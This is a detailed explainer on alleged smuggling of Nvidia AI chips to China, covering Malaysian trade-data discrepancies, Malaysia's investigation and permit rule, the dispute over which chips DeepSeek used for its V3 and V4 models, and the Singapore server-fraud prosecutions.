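Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight and insurance cannot explain a sixfold difference.

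Trade through a third place might explain part of the gap between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia. For example, a Malaysian factory could sell $10 million of ordinary servers to a Hong Kong trader, who resells them to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, while China would record an import from Malaysia because the servers were made there. The gap would grow by $10 million even though nobody had smuggled or misreported anything. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that trade through Hong Kong has traditionally distorted comparisons of US and Chinese trade figures too, so its phrase "direct evidence" seems too strong.

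Here too, the tariff code does not show which chips a server contains. Some of the servers that China recorded may have contained no controlled chips, or H20s that Nvidia could legally sell to China until April 2025. But smuggling through Malaysia could also have exceeded $3.2 billion, because the comparison misses any servers that the Chinese buyer declared as something else or as made in Taiwan.

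Even so, this is better evidence than the import surge, because it concerns goods that China says it received. Data on Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would help test it further. If these exports are too small to account for the missing $3.2 billion, legitimate trade through those places becomes a much less likely explanation.

### Data centres and server factories in Johor

The innocent explanation for the import surge is that Malaysia needed the hardware. Data-centre construction is booming there, especially in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Approved data-centre investment in Malaysia rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Microsoft had announced $2.2 billion of investment in the country by 2024.

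Malaysia also builds servers. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and Supermicro started shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with an output of up to 5,000 racks a month (TrendForce, 2025). NationGate, a manufacturer in Penang that assembles Nvidia's GPUs into servers, increased its sales by 720 per cent in 2024, to RM5.3 billion (Lim, 2025). These factories can legally import GPUs and export the finished servers to Texas, in which case the chips add to Malaysia's imports but never run in a Malaysian data centre.

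The European Union faced a similar problem when it investigated whether Chinese solar manufacturers were avoiding its duties by shipping through Malaysia and Taiwan. According to bne IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*, it found a significant change in trade patterns and extended the duties in 2016, but also concluded that many of the Malaysian and Taiwanese companies were genuine manufacturers. Investigators had to examine the companies themselves to identify the genuine ones.

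The electricity that AI servers need gives a rough check on whether Malaysia could have used the ones it bought. Taiwan's reported GPU exports to Malaysia from January 2024 through April 2025 total $11.3 billion. If all of this paid for eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would buy about 38,000 servers with 300,000 chips. An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and other equipment might add 30 per cent, so all the servers together would need about 490 megawatts.

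Malaysia has 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Teoh, so these servers would take up about a third of it. This estimate depends heavily on server prices and the share of the hardware that stayed in the country.

| Assumption | Servers | Chips | Power needed | Share of 1.4 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the value stayed in Malaysia, at $400,000 a server | 14,000 | 113,000 | 180 megawatts | 13% |
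| All of it stayed, at $300,000 a server | 38,000 | 302,000 | 490 megawatts | 35% |
| All of it stayed, at $200,000 a server | 57,000 | 453,000 | 740 megawatts | 53% |

Malaysia could house the hardware under all three assumptions, so the imports were not obviously too large for the country. But the check is far too coarse to rule out the smuggling of billions of dollars of hardware to China. If the entire $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found consisted of servers worth $300,000 each, they would need about 140 megawatts, which is less than half the difference between the first two rows of the table.

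The capacity figure is also generous, because it dates from November 2026, when Malaysia had more data centres running than in April 2025, and covers the whole country, not just Johor. Some of that capacity must serve ordinary computers. If imports had continued at the pace of early 2025 for another 18 months, the hardware would have needed about 1,750 megawatts in total, more than the entire capacity. That would have been a real reason for suspicion, although re-exports by server factories or equipment waiting for a power connection could still have explained it. OEC's total for January 2026 suggests that imports did not continue at that pace.

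Data centres in Malaysia have a reason to import many chips for Chinese customers without sending any to China, so Chinese demand alone does not establish whether chips were smuggled either. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, although Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business below half of the services they offer. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives and rented roughly 300 Nvidia servers. They reportedly took the results home and left the chips in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025).

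### The inquiry and the permit rule

Malaysia's inquiry began with the Singapore fraud case. On 3 March 2025 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for law and home affairs, said the servers in the case had gone to Malaysia, but that Singapore was not certain whether they had stayed there. The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* reports that the Malaysian trade ministry then said it was investigating. Later that month the US asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025).

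Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025 into whether smugglers were using the country as a transit hub and whether local companies were acting as proxies. The trade ministry leads the work, with help from customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

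These agencies had few records to start from. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users.

In early July Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July the Malaysian trade ministry announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would immediately require a permit. The ministry described this as a way to "close regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to its permanent list of controlled goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025). The US introduced its own licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand only in November 2026.

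The ministry based its directive on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for goods not on the control list. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the clause applies where there is knowledge or reasonable belief that someone may use the goods in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The directive covers computers and electronic assemblies as well as chips, so it still applies to an H100 installed in a server.

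The 30-day notice requirement applies if the exporter knows or believes that the chips may be used for a restricted activity, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) similarly says that the provision covers people who know of misuse or have reasonable grounds to suspect it. Some reports suggested a broader requirement. Free Malaysia Today, for example, wrote that anyone planning to handle US-origin AI chips must notify the authorities.

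A smuggler is unlikely to report such a suspicion a month in advance. The rule is more useful to customs officers, who can now hold a shipment because it has no permit, without proving that it was going to China. This was the basis for the two airport seizures in 2026. The rule does not help them much with a mislabelled crate unless they have a reason to open it.

By November 2026, the authorities had been investigating for 20 months without publishing any findings on the original allegations. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, the home minister, called the investigation "very complex" and declined to say whether the authorities had found evidence supporting the claims. The lack of findings is weak evidence for or against the allegations, because the authorities had not described what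 they checked.

Other statements that month were hard to reconcile. On 10 November Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips Speedmatrix had brought into Malaysia had since left the country (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). On 19 November a deputy minister announced a review of AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

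Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the new US requirements once Washington officially communicated them. By then the uncertainty was affecting the industry, and bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for upcoming data centres were on hold.

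Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the US for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He explained that Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, as CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported on 1 December. Washington had asked Malaysia more than a year and a half earlier to monitor every shipment.

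## The dispute over DeepSeek's hardware

Revenue and customs figures can be used to trace chips from the seller only as far as delivery. After the Chinese company DeepSeek produced an AI model that rivalled leading American ones, US officials, analysts and competitors tried to work backwards from the model to find out which chips the company had used and how it had got them.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using AI and reportedly manages $8 billion, according to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*. DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which builds on V3 and works through problems step by step. DeepSeek said its models matched or beat the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

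Some observers concluded that a talented team had managed with weaker chips, while others suspected DeepSeek had hardware it was not supposed to have. The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?* (2025) left open whether this suspicion was just "cope" from embarrassed AI developers, but added that US officials had worried about chip smuggling long before DeepSeek became famous.

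### The training run that DeepSeek described

Before the dispute began, DeepSeek stated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023. At eight chips per server, 2,048 H800s fill 256 servers.

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of these, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek used the rest to teach V3 to handle longer documents and to fine-tune its answers.

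DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It is not what DeepSeek paid for its hardware, and the company said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

A rough calculation shows whether 2,048 H800s could have done the job.

1. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. But it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
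2. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. For 14.8 trillion tokens, this makes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
3. There are about 10 billion seconds in 2.788 million hours. Each chip therefore had to perform about 327 trillion operations a second.

On paper, an H800 can do much more than this. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has the same computing power as an H100. The H100's total processing performance of about 15,800 corresponds to 1,975 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, or 988 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The run therefore needed about 17 per cent of the chips' rated 8-bit speed, or 33 per cent of their 16-bit speed. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy calculation.

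Training runs always fall well short of the chips' rated speed, because the chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Will DePue assumed that developers achieve 35 per cent of the rated speed when he estimated the size of several Chinese training runs for Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which is in line with the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported, so the stated run is feasible.

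However, the calculation shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because the company published the model, but they must rely on what it reported for the number of tokens and chip-hours. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as much text as it claimed, each chip would have needed to perform about 655 trillion operations a second. That is only a third of the chip's rated 8-bit speed, so the calculation could not expose a misstatement of that size.

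The calculation also does not cover the rest of DeepSeek's hardware. An AI company needs chips for experiments, answering users' questions and developing its next model. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, it could have used 4 per cent of them for V3 and published the same figures. The calculation cannot show how the company bought its chips either, because a smuggled H800 runs as fast as one sold legally.

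### The claim of 50,000 chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Nvidia had never been allowed to sell the H100 in China, so the claim, if true, would suggest serious smuggling. Asia Times noted that Wang gave no evidence or further details.

Patel and colleagues, who work for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, published a different estimate on 31 January. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". The Hopper generation includes the H100 as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for China. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, Wang may have confused the H100 with Hopper chips in general.

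SemiAnalysis also counted 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer had bought in 2021, bringing the total to 60,000. The breakdown below combines figures from Patel and colleagues with heise online's figure for the H20.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Could Nvidia sell it to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
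| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

Five-sixths of the chips in this estimate were types that Chinese companies had been able to buy legally. Only the 10,000 H100s would suggest smuggling just by being in China, and heise online describes them as coming from the grey market. Patel and colleagues attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster mainly to the "lag in export controls", meaning the time it took the US to restrict each new chip.

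They also wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, which does not necessarily mean it owned them. The chips were in more than one place, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. If some of the H100s were rented in another country, they might have been legal too.

The estimate's accuracy is hard to judge. Patel and colleagues presented the numbers as a belief and referred readers to another SemiAnalysis product for the detailed analysis. They were "confident" only that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $500 million would buy about 13,000 chips. They estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, enough for about 43,000 chips at the same price, or more if many were cheaper A100s and H20s.

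In its first response, the assurance that Singapore's government had repeated, Nvidia addressed only whether the chips had come from Singapore, not how many there were.

### The Select Committee and the State Department official

On 16 April 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China, released a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*, whose topics included censorship and the handling of American users' data as well as chips. The committee's summary, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), cites reports that DeepSeek had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, but raises only the possibility that the company got them by evading US rules.

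The committee had taken the number from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal, so it was not independent confirmation of the estimate. The summary also applied the suspicion to all 60,000 chips, without distinguishing the H100s, which had been illegal to sell to China, from the A100s, H800s and H20s, which had been legal.

Nine days later, the House Select Committee on China dropped the caution. In its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), the committee wrote that its report had revealed that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek had acquired them "via shell companies and third-party vendors".

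The government seemed less certain, at least in public. In June an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls". The official declined to say whether it had succeeded or to give details of the shell companies. NDTV carried the full Reuters story under the headline *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The headline's claim that DeepSeek evaded the controls goes further than the official did.

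Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the US ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 Wang had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number of chips DeepSeek had.

Nvidia disputed the H100 claim. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman said. The company did not say what it had reviewed. Its statement was also about the chips DeepSeek used, presumably to train its models, while the three sources described the chips it had. Both accounts could be right if DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and kept a smaller stock of H100s for other work.

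DeepSeek did not answer questions about the H100s or the alleged shell companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters either.

In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. It stated in the supplementary material that it had also used A100s for earlier experiments with a smaller model. This fits the part of SemiAnalysis's estimate about High-Flyer's A100s, but DeepSeek did not disclose how many chips it had or when it had bought the H800s.

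### From H100s to Blackwell

In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with thousands of smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. Buyers had allegedly installed the chips in data centres outside China, then dismantled the equipment and brought it into the country. *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025) referred to "phantom data centers" and called the report unverified.

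If the account is accurate, a smuggler could have passed an inspection, because an official or Nvidia employee who visited the data centre before the buyers dismantled it would have found every chip where the paperwork listed it. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

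In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that could reveal its use of American chips.

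Reuters treated this as government confirmation of the smuggling report. The official refused to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, so readers cannot tell whether the US had independent evidence, such as intercepted messages or satellite images, or was relying on some of the same people who had spoken to The Information.

Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines, overstretching the concept of national security" and the "expansive use of export controls". The embassy neither confirmed nor denied that the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

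The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reports that DeepSeek also did not give Nvidia or AMD, another American chipmaker, access to its new model before the release. Developers often give chipmakers early access so that the chipmakers can make a new model run well on their hardware. Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek did not. If DeepSeek was hiding Blackwells, it might have wanted to keep Nvidia's engineers away, but one analyst saw the decision as part of a Chinese government strategy to disadvantage US hardware.

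The model, V4, came out in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* described the model's design as a step towards making Chinese AI less dependent on American technology, but said it had probably still relied on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek was also widely reported to be training on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform as of May 2026, found no confirmation of this in DeepSeek's own documentation.

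### Traces in the published models

DePue published the first detailed technical evidence about V4's hardware on 12 November 2026, in an analysis for Unemployment Labs. The analysis uses only the models' weights, the parameter values that DeepSeek had released publicly.

Before training begins, a computer fills a new model with random-looking numbers, which a formula generates from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the same seed arranges the numbers differently on chips with different core counts. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original pattern. DePue recovered these traces and searched for the combination of seed and hardware that would reproduce them.

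V3's weights matched the Hopper generation, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account. The weights of V4's small version, Flash, matched the B200 or B300, which are Blackwell chips with 148 cores. The weights of its large version, Pro, matched the GB200 or GB300, which are Blackwell chips with 152 cores. DePue confirmed the match for Flash on a physical Blackwell chip.

The result is unlikely to be a coincidence. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some unrelated numbers would appear to match by luck, but he calculated that the best of these matches would reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time.

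Specially configured AMD hardware could leave a similar pattern, but DePue ruled it out for Flash and considered it very unlikely for Pro. Even if DeepSeek had used such hardware, that would not help the company much, because the US also restricts its export to China.

The traces show which chip created the original random numbers, and DePue infers that the same kind of chip did the training. DeepSeek could in theory have started a model on a few Blackwells and trained it on other chips, but this would be odd, and nobody has offered a reason for it. His analysis therefore strongly supports one part of the official's claim, that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips, and suggests that the company did not remove every technical sign of them.

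DePue's findings do not support the claim about Inner Mongolia, because the pattern in the weights would be the same if the chips had been in Malaysia. He states that his findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules.

### How many chips

Much of the public argument has compared two figures that measure different things and do not contradict each other. DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips is the size of the cluster it used for one training run, while SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 is an estimate of all the chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use.

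The documented minimum is only 2,048 H800s and an unstated number of A100s, both from DeepSeek's own papers. For V4, DePue estimates that Flash needed about 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells and Pro about 2,000 to 2,500. Since the two models matched different chips, DeepSeek probably had access to at least 3,000 Blackwells in total, which is consistent with the "thousands" in The Information's report. But the estimates are highly uncertain, and DePue's full range for Pro alone is 750 to 6,000.

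At his price of $70,000 per chip, buying 3,000 Blackwells would cost $210 million. Renting them for the two or three months of a training run would be much cheaper.

The figures of 50,000 and 60,000 are plausible for a company with many users, but they come from one firm's estimate, and the committee's report does not make them more reliable. Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s is the weakest because he offered no evidence, SemiAnalysis contradicted it within days, and the three people who told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s said the number was far smaller.

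### H800s or H100s

DePue's analysis leaves little doubt that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for V4. It is harder to establish whether the Hopper chips used for V3 were H800s, as DeepSeek stated, or H100s.

CSIS's *DeepSeek* gives a reason not to rely on the company's statement that it trained V3 on H800s. If DeepSeek had used H100s in its own data centre, saying so would have amounted to admitting a breach of US law, so the company would have written "H800" in its report whether or not it was true.

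None of the technical checks can distinguish between the two chips. They calculate at the same speed, so the feasibility calculation gives the same result for both, and they leave the same traces in a model's weights.

The design of V3 is the best evidence that DeepSeek was telling the truth about its hardware. To work around the H800's main weakness, slow connections between chips, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to manage communication, wrote low-level code for the purpose, and limited each token to four servers at a time to reduce traffic. The technology writer Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that these decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He wrote that with H100s, the company would probably have used a larger cluster and fewer of these workarounds.

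The argument is good, but "only" is too strong, because some of the measures address the links between servers, which would also slow down a cluster of H100s. A company with both kinds of chip might also design its software for whichever it had more of. The evidence supports the view that DeepSeek had many H800s and built V3 to suit them, but it does not rule out that it had H100s elsewhere.

Another apparent confirmation is much weaker evidence. In January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about documents Nvidia had given the committee. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), quotes Nvidia's internal reporting as stating that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The quotation does not show that Nvidia checked the figure itself.

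However, the same sentence appears in the abstract of DeepSeek's report. The report's introduction also contains a second phrase that Moolenaar quotes from the Nvidia records, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia's staff had apparently copied both from the report.

Moolenaar used the quotations to argue that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of H800s. Nvidia said the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem" and improve its own products. The two phrases are not evidence that Nvidia helped in this way, because DeepSeek had used them to describe its own work, but other documents that the committee obtained may be. Moolenaar also assumed that DeepSeek used H800s, which conflicts with the theory that V3 depended on smuggled H100s.

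### Whether anyone broke the law

If DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, it could easily have bought them legally. CSIS notes that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023. At $300,000 a server, the 256 servers for V3 would cost about $77 million, less than 1 per cent of that amount, and even 10,000 H800s would come to only about 4 per cent. IFP's *The H20 Problem* states that the H800 was on the market for just under seven months before the ban, but that was long enough for an order of this size.

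The model of a chip does not show whether it was acquired lawfully, though. An H800 that a trader brought into China in 2024 without a licence would be contraband, but identical to one that Nvidia had sold to a Chinese customer the year before. Investigators would need invoices or serial numbers to tell them apart. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had acquired its H800s lawfully, but did not give dates or name the sellers.

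H100s in a Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence of a violation. The statements of Reuters' three sources are therefore the most incriminating evidence about DeepSeek's older hardware, even though the sources are anonymous and gave no number. The presence of H100s would not necessarily show that DeepSeek had smuggled them, since a middleman might have brought them into China and sold them on. The company's liability would then depend on what it did and what it knew.

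For the Blackwells, almost everything depends on where they were and who owned them.

| Where DeepSeek used the Blackwells | Position under US rules before November 2026 |
|---|---|
| In its own data centre in China | Illegal export or re-export unless BIS had issued a licence |
| In a data centre abroad that DeepSeek or another Chinese company owned | The owner needed a licence |
| In an independent company's data centre abroad, over the internet | Generally allowed, with exceptions such as weapons-related use |

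The official and The Information both place the Blackwell chips in China, which would make them contraband unless they were exported under licence. DePue notes that there are no reports of licences for Blackwell exports to China. But the State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was also trying to get remote access to US chips through data centres in Southeast Asia.

Other Chinese developers appear to have trained models in this way. According to China Money Network, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot AI, a rival of DeepSeek, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. DePue found that Moonshot's newest models contained the same kind of Blackwell traces as V4-Pro. Such traces could therefore come from training abroad as well as from the use of smuggled chips.

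US officials began looking into DeepSeek's chips in January 2025 but had not published any findings by December 2026. The government's public case rests on two interviews with unnamed officials, neither of whom explained how the government knew. The committee has published more, but its chip count comes from SemiAnalysis. In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar stated as fact that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". By then, every chip in SemiAnalysis's estimate was restricted, including the A100s that High-Flyer had bought in 2021, before they were restricted.

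The serial numbers of DeepSeek's servers would be far better evidence, because a manufacturer could match them to a sale, as Gigabyte did with the Blackwell system reportedly found in Shanghai. Investigators could then ask the original buyer how the machines reached China. A contract showing that DeepSeek rented the Blackwells from a data centre abroad could also clear it of smuggling them, but the company has not published one.

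## The Singapore fraud prosecutions

Singapore's police can obtain order forms, emails and bank statements, records that outside analysts studying DeepSeek could not see. The police have used this power to investigate how several local companies bought servers from Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus. By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, mainly with fraud and money laundering rather than sending chips to China. All of the cases were still pending.

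### The raids and the first hearings

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The police were investigating 22 people and companies for fraud at that point, and customs officers were looking into possible breaches of customs and import-export laws.

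Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, both Singaporeans, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, which sold computing power over the internet. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who the police say controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

Mothership (2025) reported that the first charge sheets did not name the supplier and referred to the goods only as "the items". Prosecutors accused Wei and Woon of falsely stating in 2024 that they would transfer the items only to the authorised recipient, and Li of falsely claiming in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user.

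On 6 March, prosecutors identified Dell as the supplier in the first charge against Wei and Woon and also accused both men of defrauding Supermicro. They charged Li under the Computer Misuse Act over access to a bank account that Luxuriate Your Life allegedly used for transfers. By then investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and were asking banks for statements, according to *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025).

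The prosecution asked to keep the men in custody for another eight days. Lawyers for Wei and Woon did not object, but Li's lawyer, Wendell Wong, argued that the request was for the investigators' convenience and that nobody had called his client a flight risk. The prosecutor replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate evidence. He pointed to a close association between Li, his wife and a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf) of a company in the case. The judge granted the extension.

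On 13 March prosecutors gave the first estimate of the transactions' value: about US$250 million in Wei's and Woon's cases and US$140 million in Li's (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). The often-quoted figure of US$390 million therefore combines two sets of purchases by different companies. The police have described a conspiracy among the Aperia executives but have not said that Li was part of it.

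At roughly US$300,000 each, US$390 million would buy about 1,300 servers. Prosecutors did not say how many servers there were or which chips they contained, and Wei's lawyer, Shashi Nathan, said he wanted to see proof of the value, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore prosecutors say US servers fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Prosecutors also said they believed Wei had received an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus. The court offered bail of S$1 million to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon.

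### The charges added in 2026

More than a year passed before prosecutors charged anyone else. On 2 April 2026 they charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. In July they brought further charges against all four defendants. They also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia Group companies, the first companies to be charged, and alleged that the Aperia executives had deceived another supplier, Asus.

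The fifth person is Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old Chinese national. He was a director of the Singapore company Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). On 13 November prosecutors charged Shi with 41 offences and also charged both companies.

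| Accused | Role | Charges announced by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
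| Shi Bingzhe | Senior officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
| Aperia International | Aperia Group company | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Aperia Group company | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Aperia Group company | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Company that Li allegedly controlled | 2 of fraud |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Alleged buyers of servers from Aperia International | Money laundering |

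The three Aperia companies face eight fraud charges in total, the same number as each executive, probably because the charges concern the same statements. The police say the executives made those statements as key officers, so the companies are liable too.

Li's two remaining charges concern other companies. Prosecutors accuse him of helping someone gain unauthorised access to one company's bank account and of helping a director of another company neglect his duties. Together with the fraudulent trading charge, these allegations suggest that Li did business through companies that other people ran on paper. That would fit the usual pattern of a front company, although the police have not used the term.

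### What prosecutors have to prove

The offence is fraud by false representation under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code. The police describe the alleged fraud against Dell in the most detail, and it has four parts.

1. Dell asked who would be using the servers.
2. Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly agreed to tell the Singapore branch of a Dell company that Aperia International would be the end user.
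3. The police say this was false. Their statement, the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), does not name the real end user.
4. The three allegedly acted dishonestly. An honest mistake about who would use the servers would not be fraud.

The alleged statements to Dell, Supermicro and Asus date from November 2023 to February 2025. In each case, an Aperia executive allegedly said that one of the group's companies would be the end user.

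The allegations against Li have changed slightly. He was first charged with falsely naming Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. In July 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleged that he had made two false statements to Supermicro in November 2023: that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was one of its employees. A court could decide whether Li was an employee without hearing evidence about the servers.

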